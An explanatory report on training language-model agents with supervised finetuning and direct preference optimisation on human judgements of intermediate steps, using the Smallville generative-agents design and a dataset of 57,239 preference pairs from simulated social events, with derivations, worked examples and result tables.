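# Training language-model agents on human judgements of their intermediate steps: supervised finetuning and direct preference optimisation

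## Agents and the decisions inside a run

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model receives a description of the situation, produces an action, receives the result, and continues until the task ends. Developers build such agents to search the web, write software, handle customer requests and play the characters in simulated towns. A run contains many decisions that do not appear in its final result, such as what to look up, what to remember and what to do next. People can judge these intermediate steps, and developers can train the model on the judgements. Supervised finetuning (SFT) makes the outputs that people accepted more probable, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) widens the gap in probability between accepted and rejected outputs. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues,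 2026) applied both methods in turn to 57,239 pairs of accepted and rejected outputs from simulated social events.

### From a language model to an agent

On its own, a language model only continues text. It splits its input into short units, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the output is complete. The model is therefore a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each possible output $y$ for any input $x$. SFT and DPO both train the model by changing these probabilities.

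To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program called the harness. As the software developer Simon Willison describes it, the model can request an action, the harness carries it out, and the outcome goes back into the model's input. For example, if the model writes a request to search a library catalogue, the harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

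The complete record of a run is its *trajectory*. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write it as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the state of the agent and its surroundings at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the agent takes at that step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods, puts the length of agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering setup in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

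For each decision, the model receives only the tokens that the harness gives it, called the *decision context*, rather than the state itself. The context lacks parts of the state that the agent has not observed, such as the contents of a web page it has not opened, and parts that the harness leaves out on purpose. The harness has to be selective because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, and Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows. This matters when judging a step because an action can be sensible given the evidence in the context and still be wrong. The fault may then lie with an earlier step that kept the necessary evidence out.

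### One cycle of a generative agent

Most agent designs divide the work among *modules*, each of which handles one kind of decision. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, describe modules for the agent's profile, memory, planning and actions. The design behind the main human-labelled case comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), in which one general-purpose chat model made all the decisions for 25 characters in Smallville, a small sandbox town like those in the game *The Sims*. Park, Morris and colleagues note that words like "decides" and "remembers" are shorthand when the subject is a program, and this report uses them in the same way.

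A cycle begins when the agent perceives events near it. The program writes each event as a time-stamped sentence in a long list, the memory stream, and asks the model to rate the memory's importance from 1 to 10, where 1 is as mundane as brushing one's teeth and 10 is as poignant as a break-up or a college acceptance. The model gave tidying a room a 2 and inviting a crush on a date an 8. The model scores each memory when it is stored, before anyone can know which later decisions will use it.

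When a decision comes up, the stream is too long to show the model whole. The program turns the current situation into a query $q$ and scores every memory $m$ against it:

$$\text{score}(m, q) = \alpha \cdot \text{relevance}(m, q) + \beta \cdot \text{recency}(m) + \gamma \cdot \text{importance}(m)$$

Relevance is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions. Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is the stored score. Park and colleagues rescale each quantity so that its lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, and set all three weights to 1. The program then puts as many of the top-ranked memories as fit into the decision context. Wang and colleagues give the same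 weighted sum as the general form of memory retrieval in the agents they survey.

The agent reflects less often, when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day in Smallville. The program then shows the model the agent's 100 latest records and asks for the three most salient questions they raise. It retrieves memories for each question and asks for five insights, with pointers to the records that support them. The program adds these insights to the stream as new memories. Importance scores therefore affect both which memories the program retrieves and when the agent reflects.

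The model plans the day in outline, as five to eight chunks, then divides these into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan goes into the stream too. At each time step the model reads the new observations and a summary of related memories, and either continues the plan or reacts. If it reacts, the program rewrites the rest of the plan, and if the reaction involves another character, the model writes the conversation line by line. The agent's actions become observations for the characters nearby, who go through the same cycle.

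Each module makes a separate call to the model with its own decision context, so a person could judge each call as a step. Gao and colleagues use this design and give every agent an explicit goal. They write the context as $x = (o, g, \mathcal{R}, z)$, where $o$ is the current observations, $g$ the goal, $\mathcal{R}$ the retrieved memories and $z$ local details of the agent's situation. Their policy is $\pi(y \mid x, k)$, where $k$ identifies the module. All the modules share one set of model weights, so training on importance scores could in principle change how the agent talks.

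### How one importance score changes an action

An invented example shows how much a small judgement can affect what an agent does. At 2 p.m. an agent, Ana, has to plan her afternoon. Her stream holds three memories, but the context has room for only one. Each memory has a cosine similarity to the query "What should Ana do this afternoon?" and an importance score from the model. Twenty hours ago she heard that choir rehearsal had moved to 3 p.m. today (similarity 0.60, importance 2). An hour ago she saw that the library had new novels on display (0.40, 3). Six hours ago she brushed her teeth (0.20, 1). The second version changes only the rehearsal's importance score, from 2 to 8. All entries below are after rescaling.

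| Memory | Recency | Relevance | Importance (rehearsal = 2) | Total | Importance (rehearsal = 8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal moved to 3 p.m. | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | **2.00** |
| New novels at the library | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | **2.50** | 0.29 | 1.79 |
| Brushed her teeth | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

With the low score, the library memory enters the context and the model plans an afternoon of reading. With the high score, the rehearsal memory enters instead and Ana goes to sing. The planning module is the same in both versions. The mistake was in the score from the evening before, which no onlooker would see Ana act on, and someone who saw only the decision context would find either plan reasonable.

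Rescaling lowers the library memory's importance from 1.00 to 0.29, even though its score stays at 3, because the rehearsal now sets the top of the scale. In a long stream that already holds memories scored near 1 and near 10, the ends of the scale would stay the same and only the rehearsal's importance would change. Rescaling also exaggerates small differences in recency. The raw values for the rehearsal and the library are 0.905 and 0.995, which become 0 and 1.

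Similar retrieval failures occurred in Smallville. When Park and colleagues asked the character Tom about a Valentine's Day party, he said he was not sure there was one, but that he needed to discuss the mayoral election with the hostess at the party. The program had retrieved his plan for that conversation but not his memory of hearing about the party. Park and colleagues do not establish whether importance, recency or relevance caused the failure.

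### What a person can say about a step

The simplest judgement is to accept or reject an output. The model can learn to imitate an accepted output, but a rejection alone doesn't show what it should have produced. A person can also choose among several candidates for the same context, which gives *preference pairs* of the accepted output and each rejected one. The choice is limited to what the model produced, so the accepted output may still be bad if all the candidates are. A correction avoids this problem but takes more work, because the person has to write the output. Gao and colleagues combine choosing and correcting by having annotators pick one of three candidates or write their own output, which then counts as preferred to all three.

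Ratings place a step on a fixed scale instead. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts rate 8,509 steps by tool-using agents as +1 (correct and advances the task), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (incorrect or harmful). With a scale like this, raters can reject every candidate step or approve them all. They can also give a 0 to a reasonable attempt that leads nowhere, such as opening a valid link that returns an error.

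The two projects have different rules for labelling sound reasoning that rests on an earlier mistake. Gao and colleagues tell annotators to judge each output using only the information in its decision context. Fan and colleagues give −1 to every step that depends on an error, until the agent corrects the error or turns to an unrelated subtask. Ana's afternoon at the library could pass under the first rule but would fail under the second. Human judgements of a step therefore depend partly on the instructions, and labels from different projects may not mean the same thing.

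### Judging the finished run, and the problem of credit

Judging whether a run succeeded takes less work than judging each step, and for many tasks a program can check the answer. Judging afterwards can also show that a part of the agent matters. When 100 people ranked interview answers from different versions of the Smallville agents, Park and colleagues found that removing reflections lowered the believability rating from 29.89 to 26.88, and removing all memory lowered it to 21.21. These ratings show a module's average value, but they can't identify which reflection led a character to make a mistake.

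Whether a run succeeds is a poor guide to whether each of its steps was correct. Across the four sets of tasks that Fan and colleagues labelled, 4 to 14% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect, and 26 to 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct. Their rule about dependent steps increases the number of steps counted as errors, so judging each step on its own would probably find even more correct steps in the failed runs. Training that imitates whole successful runs therefore copies some mistakes, and training that penalises whole failed runs also penalises many correct steps.

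Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is the *credit-assignment* problem. In an example from Zhang, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. One score for the whole run, as *TRACE* (2026) puts the complaint, obscures whether a turn found decisive evidence, added redundant material or discarded an answer the agent already had. A standard way to define the credit of an action is its *advantage*:

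$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s, a)$ is the expected reward at the end of the run if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected reward from that state if it follows its usual policy. Credit depends on what would have happened under other actions, so a transcript may not reveal it. Zhang constructs a case in which two possible worlds produce identical histories, actions and outcomes, but the action helps in one and does harm in the other.

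Zhang and colleagues asked three experts to find the *decisive error* in each of 184 failures, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The work was slow, taking the experts 84 hours in total, or almost half an hour per failure, and each was unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. Current language models also often miss the step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted recent models with logs from the same collection. The best result was 52% of steps correctly identified on short runs of about 9 steps, and 39% on long runs of about 29. These figures are rough, because the percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, and at that size a single long run changes the long-run result by over three points.

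Researchers have proposed three ways to judge the steps in a run. The first is to have a person judge each step on the evidence in its decision context, so that nobody has to trace a result back to its cause. The second is to judge a step by its consequences, as *TRACE* does when it credits a turn with the subsequent rise in the likelihood of the correct answer. The third is to compare longer stretches of a run, because a step's value may be clear only when it is considered with the steps around it.

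## How the two methods learn from a labelled step

Suppose Ana's planning module runs at 2 p.m. again, this time with the rehearsal memory in its context. The model proposes three plans: read at the library until five, leave at 2:40 for the 3 p.m. rehearsal, or finish a chapter first and reach the rehearsal at four. An annotator picks the second. In the dataset of Gao and colleagues, each record of such a decision holds the prompt, the module that made the call, the accepted output $y^+$ and the rejected outputs. SFT takes one example from this record, the accepted plan in its context, while DPO takes two pairs, because the annotator preferred the accepted plan to each of the others.

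The six modules share one model, so its input has to specify the module $k$. For the same memories, the right output might be a number for the importance module and a spoken line for the dialogue module. Each module has its own prompt, which can specify $k$. Below, $x$ stands for the decision context together with $k$.

### Imitating the accepted output

The log-probability of an output $y$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

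$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. SFT adjusts the weights to reduce the average negative log-probability of the accepted outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\right]$$

If Ana's accepted plan has a log-probability of −20, it contributes 20 to this average. Raising the log-probability to −18 makes the plan about 7.4 ($e^2$) times as likely.

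The SFT loss doesn't include the rejected plans, so the update is the same whether the annotator turned down two sensible alternatives or two absurd ones. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025), which applies both SFT and DPO to single actions by search agents, notes the same limit. Raising the probability of the accepted plan lowers the total probability of everything else, since probabilities must sum to 1, but a rejected plan with similar wording may still become more likely.

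### Leaving out text from the environment

In these records the context comes first and the loss covers only the output that follows. Training on a whole trajectory takes more care, because the model's own text alternates with text from its surroundings. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, trained web-searching agents on trajectories of reasoning, actions and observations. They gave each token $w_i$ a mask value $m_i$, equal to 1 for reasoning and actions and 0 for observations:

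$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(w_i \mid c, w_{<i})$$

Here $c$ is the task. The observations stay in the context, so the model still conditions its later actions on them, but it is not trained to write them.

If Ana searches the library catalogue, the catalogue produces the list of titles. Without the mask, SFT would train the model to produce such lists itself. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, describes this error as treating the search engine's output as the model's own choice. It advises developers to build the mask segment by segment as they record the trajectory, and to stop the program if the mask leaves no tokens to train on. Wu and colleagues mask observations because earlier experiments found that masking generally improves performance and robustness.

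For SFT on human judgements, a better test of whether to train on a piece of text than the guide's rule is whether the agent will have to produce that kind of text when it runs. The guide's rule is to train only on tokens that the model wrote, which is too strict if taken literally. It would exclude every accepted output in the data of Gao and colleagues, because GPT-4o or an annotator wrote them, not the smaller models that learned from them.

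Masking may also have a drawback. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, finetuned two sizes of the Qwen3 model on 50,000 runs in a command-line terminal, once with the usual mask and once with observations included in the loss. They then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. After SFT alone, the smaller model solved 4.5% of test tasks per attempt with the mask and 4.4% without, while the larger model solved 9.2% with the mask and 7.9% without. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model did better without the mask (7.2% against 5.6%). The larger model trained without the mask still did worse on single attempts, but with 16 attempts per task it solved 24 of the 89 tasks, compared with 21 for the version trained with the mask. Including observations therefore helped mainly after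 a second stage of training in which the model explored for itself. DPO on a fixed set of pairs involves no such exploration, so these results are weak evidence for dropping the mask before DPO.

### From a choice to a reward

SFT discards the information about what the annotator rejected. The established way to use this information was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first trained a separate reward model to predict people's choices, then trained the language model to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

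Their derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring one output to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. If two outputs have equal rewards, the model predicts that annotators prefer each one half the time. With a gap of 1, they prefer the better output 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95% of the time. The model therefore allows for annotators who sometimes pick the worse output. Adding the same amount to the reward of every output in a context doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

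### The best policy under a penalty

The next ingredient is the goal that RLHF sets for the language model, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the outputs that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for outputs like the ones people judged, and a model that maximised reward alone could repeat a few high-scoring answers.

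This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

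The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity to minimise can be written as $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

For example, if two plans are equally likely under the reference model but one has a reward 0.1 higher, the best policy with $\beta = 0.05$ makes the better plan $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.5$, the better plan is only about 1.2 times as likely.

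Developers can't compute $\pi^*$ directly from this formula because they don't know the reward, and $Z(x)$ sums over every text the model could write.

### Cancelling the normalising term

Rafailov and colleagues avoid both problems by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

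The reward of an output is now $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio, plus a term that depends only on the context. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model means subtracting the reward of the rejected output from that of the accepted one. Both plans respond to the same context, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

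Every quantity left in this formula is the probability of an output that the annotator saw. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

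Labels on single steps suit this derivation. All the candidates for Ana's plan share the same observations, goal, memories and module, so the normalising terms cancel exactly. They would not cancel if the outputs came from different contexts, as in two whole runs once their first actions differ.

The derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes how annotators choose and that $\pi$ can be any distribution, whereas a real network has to fit every context with one set of weights. It therefore identifies the policy that would be optimal under these assumptions, and training on a limited number of pairs may produce a different one.

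### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair changes the model. Let $\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. Let $v(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y^-) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\big(v(y^+) - v(y^-)\big)\Big]$$

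Training moves the weights against this gradient. The last bracket makes the accepted output more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front scales the update. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. The factor shrinks as the accepted output's implicit reward rises above the rejected output's, and approaches 1 as it falls below. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

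For a worked example, say that the reference model gives Ana's accepted plan a log-probability of −20 and the library plan −21. After some training the values are −18 and −25. With $\beta = 0.05$, the setting of Gao and colleagues, the implicit rewards are

$$\hat{r}(y^+) = 0.05 \times (-18 + 20) = 0.10, \qquad \hat{r}(y^-) = 0.05 \times (-25 + 21) = -0.20$$

The margin between them is 0.30. The loss on this pair falls from $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$ to $-\log \sigma(0.30) = 0.554$, and the weighting factor falls from 0.50 to 0.43. The reference model already gave the accepted plan a log-probability one unit higher, but that lead doesn't reduce the loss, which measures change from the reference. The loss would also be 0.554 if the log-probability of the accepted plan had dropped to −22 and that of the library plan to −29, which is an instance of likelihood displacement.

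The accepted plan is now 7.4 times as likely as before and the library plan about 55 times less likely. Even so, with $\beta = 0.05$ the implied probability of the annotator's choice is only 57%. The same change in the model gives very different results with larger values of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Margin | Implied probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Weighting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
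| 0.05 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 65% | 0.437 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.05 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the pair has almost no further influence once the gap between the two log-probabilities has widened by 6, which gives a margin of 3. With $\beta = 0.05$, the gap would have to widen by 60 to reach the same margin, so a small $\beta$ lets the model move much further from the reference model. How far it moves also depends on the size and number of the updates. Gao and colleagues made one pass through the pairs, with a learning rate a tenth of the one they used for SFT.

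Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, so 0.05 is a fairly loose setting. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises an experiment in which loosening the constraint raised a model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, from 12.36 to 16.25. Loosening it further lowered the score. The best value for an agent's plans or memory scores could well be different.

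### Why supervised finetuning usually comes first

DPO needs a reference model, which is usually a model trained with SFT. In the original procedure, developers sample both outputs of a pair from the SFT model, so both are things it tends to write. When no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first finetune on the preferred outputs to bring the reference model closer to the source of the data. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate the candidates and trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, which created a similar mismatch. They finetuned the smaller models on the accepted outputs, then started DPO from those finetuned models.

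SFT can also teach things that DPO can't, because it trains on every token of the accepted output. If the accepted and rejected plans open with the same ten tokens, those tokens have the same probability in both plans and cancel out of the margin. DPO therefore doesn't directly train the shared opening, which might contain the format that the harness expects. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that a good SFT model lets preference training refine behaviour instead of teaching basic skills.

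Once the model has those skills, more imitation may add little. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on summaries of forum posts, starting from a model already finetuned on human-written summaries. Further SFT on the preferred summaries brought no significant improvement. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated DPO's summaries above the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the RLHF method they tested.

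The two stages can use different data. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), which examines the trade-off between the stages, defines a separate dataset for each. Gao and colleagues draw both datasets from the same records, so the model trains on the accepted plan twice, first alone and then in comparison with the alternatives. In both stages they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that modify them.

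### How one choice becomes two pairs

When an annotator chooses one of three candidates, as with Ana's plan, the choice gives two pairs. When the annotator writes a new output instead, it is paired with each of the three candidates, which gives three. Gao and colleagues don't pair the two rejected plans with each other, because the annotator didn't say which was worse. Annotators wrote 1,217 outputs, so under these rules the 57,239 pairs come from 28,011 decisions.

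The two pairs from one selection are not independent evidence, since both record the same person's preference for the same plan. But the DPO loss treats them as separate choices. A written correction produces three pairs, so it counts one and a half times as much as a selection. SFT avoids this imbalance because each decision supplies one accepted output.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, describe a loss that keeps the choice whole. For a set $S$ of candidates, it is the negative log-probability of picking the accepted one:

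$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{choice}} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat{r}_\theta(x,y^+)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{\hat{r}_\theta(x,y)}}$$

With two candidates, the whole-choice loss is exactly the DPO loss. With three, it starts with a weight of one third on each rejected plan and two thirds on the accepted one. Applying DPO to the two pairs starts with a weight of one half on each rejected plan and 1 on the accepted one, so its initial push is 1.5 times as strong for the same human decision. Tang and Feng report that their family of losses outperformed pairwise methods on chat benchmarks, but whether it would do so for an agent's steps is an open question.

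### How researchers have varied the method

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts later versions of DPO into four groups, by whether they change the data, the way the model learns, the constraint or the properties of the resulting model. Some of the changes to the data matter for labelled steps. KTO needs each output to be marked only as desirable or undesirable, so it could use a rejected step that has no accepted alternative. ODPO requires a wider margin when one output is much better than the other, whereas plain DPO treats narrow and obvious preferences alike. Other versions add ties to the choice model, for cases where annotators find two plans equally good.

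The survey also compares the units that people or programs judge, from single tokens to whole turns of a conversation. Step-DPO, for instance, builds preference pairs from correct and incorrect steps in mathematical reasoning. Liu and colleagues warn that training too hard on individual steps can make the whole output less coherent. This is a concern for agents, whose plans, memories and actions have to fit together.

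Plain DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, which resemble the model's own outputs less and less as training changes the model. Online versions collect new pairs from the current model during training. They need a steady supply of new judgements, so many use a language model as the judge. Two other methods, ORPO and SimPO, need no reference model. ORPO merges SFT and preference learning into a single stage. SimPO scores an output by its average log-probability per token, which reduces DPO's tendency to favour long responses.

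None of the versions is clearly the best. Liu and colleagues compared ten training methods on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. ORPO had the highest average on the base version of Mistral-7B, at 31.6, against 26.8 for DPO and 25.4 for SFT alone, but several other methods beat it on the base version of Llama-3-8B. On the instruction-trained versions of the two models, DPO scored 0.7 and 0.4 points below the starting model. These benchmarks mostly have fixed correct answers, so they are a better measure of whether preference training preserves general ability than of whether people prefer the results.

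## A dataset of 57,239 preference pairs from simulated social events

Benchmarks with fixed answers can't measure whether people would find an agent's plans and invitations sensible. Gao and colleagues built a program called SimPref to collect such judgements. It uses Smallville's artwork to simulate a town where agents must organise a social event together.

### Events that depend on invitations

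Gao and colleagues set up 40 events with 60 character profiles. They collected training data on 30 events and kept the other 10 for testing. In each event, a host knows nearly all the details and the participants know only some. The host has to share the details, and the participants have to ask for what they are missing, remember it and turn up. An event can succeed in many ways, so different candidate outputs for a single step can all be reasonable.

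In an earlier study, *A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o agents through eight events, each with a basic version in which every participant received the event information and a hard version in which only the host did. The average score fell from 7.44 out of 10 in the basic version to 5.08 in the hard version, and the score for fulfilling one's role fell from 7.04 to 3.21, because hosts failed to invite people and participants failed to take part. GPT-4o also wrote the candidate outputs for SimPref, so the annotators were choosing among proposals from a model known to be weak at this kind of task.

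An agent in SimPref can go somewhere, do an activity that it describes in words, or start a conversation. Each action has an estimated duration and a description that other agents can observe. The agent chooses a new action when the current one ends, or earlier if an event or a conversation interrupts it.

### What the annotators did

For each labelled decision, the program showed the annotator GPT-4o's three candidates in random order. GPT-4o took about five seconds to produce them, compared with one second for an ordinary agent's single output, so the program adjusted the passage of time for the agents being annotated.

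The interface also let annotators look at what other agents were doing. This helped them follow the event, but it could also show them things the agent they were judging had no way of knowing, such as that the café was empty. The rule about judging from the decision context alone was meant to keep such information out of their judgements, but it worked only if annotators could set aside what they had seen elsewhere on the map.

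Eight annotators made the judgements after a supervised practice phase. Gao and colleagues told them to judge competence, not social taste. For example, an annotator who finds choirs dull should still prefer the plan that gets Ana to rehearsal on time. This instruction probably removes some disagreement, but some choices have no clearly competent answer, such as whether a host should invite a neighbour now or finish setting out the chairs first.

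Each decision received one label from one annotator, so nobody can calculate how often two annotators would have agreed. As a rough comparison, Fan and colleagues had two experts label every run by their tool-using agents, and the experts gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. The experts agreed less on tasks with complex interactions.

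People agree less when they compare open-ended answers. For *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had researchers choose between two answers to general prompts or call a tie. The two annotators whose labels they kept agreed on 266 of 400 items (kappa 0.482). Choosing the best of three GPT-4o plans is more like this task than like marking a tool call correct or incorrect, so agreement in SimPref may well have been closer to the lower figure.

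Random disagreement weakens the training signal, but the model can learn annotators' consistent habits. Each annotator made about 3,500 decisions on average, so one person's liking for long and polite invitations, for example, could affect a sizeable part of the data.

### From decisions to pairs

The pairing rules imply that annotators made 28,011 decisions. They wrote their own output in 1,217 of these, so by this count they accepted one of GPT-4o's candidates in the other 26,794, or almost 96% of the time. They may not have thought every accepted output was good, since writing a better one takes more work than picking the best of three. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't show how much the human choices shaped the trained models and how much GPT-4o's text did.

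The pairs cover six modules, including those for planning, importance scores, reflection and dialogue. Two modules account for over 70% of the pairs, and Gao and colleagues warn that this imbalance could bias joint training towards the modules that appear most often.

Annotators did not directly judge memory retrieval. They judged only importance scores, while the program calculated recency and relevance, and they could not mark a retrieved set of memories as wrong. If the program mistakenly gives a memory low relevance, the labels can help only by raising its importance enough to compensate.

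### Training and results

Gao and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. SFT and DPO each took one pass through the data. The learning rate for SFT was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the Qwen models and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for Llama. Examples could be up to 4,096 tokens long, and training used two A100 GPUs.

The LoRA matrices had rank 16, which limits how complex a change they can make to each original weight matrix. In the two smaller models, Gao and colleagues adapted all four projection matrices in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. In the 14B model they adapted only two of the four. Finetuning could therefore change less of each attention layer in the 14B model, which complicates comparisons between model sizes.

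They tested the models on the 10 held-out events, with three runs of each. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2, scored the runs on five measures. Four of these closely resemble measures that Tian and colleagues designed and had GPT-4o mini score. The fifth, temporal adherence, measures whether agents keep to the event's time. Higher scores are better, and the last column gives the simple average of the five measures.

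| Model | Location adherence | Temporal adherence | Role fulfilment | Requirement consistency | Interaction quality | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, base | 1.51 | 1.71 | 2.13 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 1.82 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 2.27 | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.93 | 2.60 | 2.67 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT+DPO | 2.33 | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.89 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.35 | 2.12 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| Qwen 14B, SFT | 2.21 | 2.48 | 2.85 | 2.55 | 2.35 | 2.49 |
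| Qwen 14B, SFT+DPO | 2.41 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 2.47 | 2.57 |
| Llama 8B, base | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| Llama 8B, SFT | 2.37 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 2.93 | 2.64 | 2.71 |
| Llama 8B, SFT+DPO | 2.75 | 2.56 | 3.08 | 2.91 | 2.71 | 2.80 |
| GPT-4o | 2.39 | 2.94 | 2.81 | 3.07 | 2.30 | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.75 | 2.51 | 3.02 | 2.84 | 2.95 | 2.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 2.97 | 3.05 | 3.09 | 3.01 | 2.96 |
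| Human reference | 3.12 | 3.07 | 3.25 | 3.41 | 3.09 | 3.19 |

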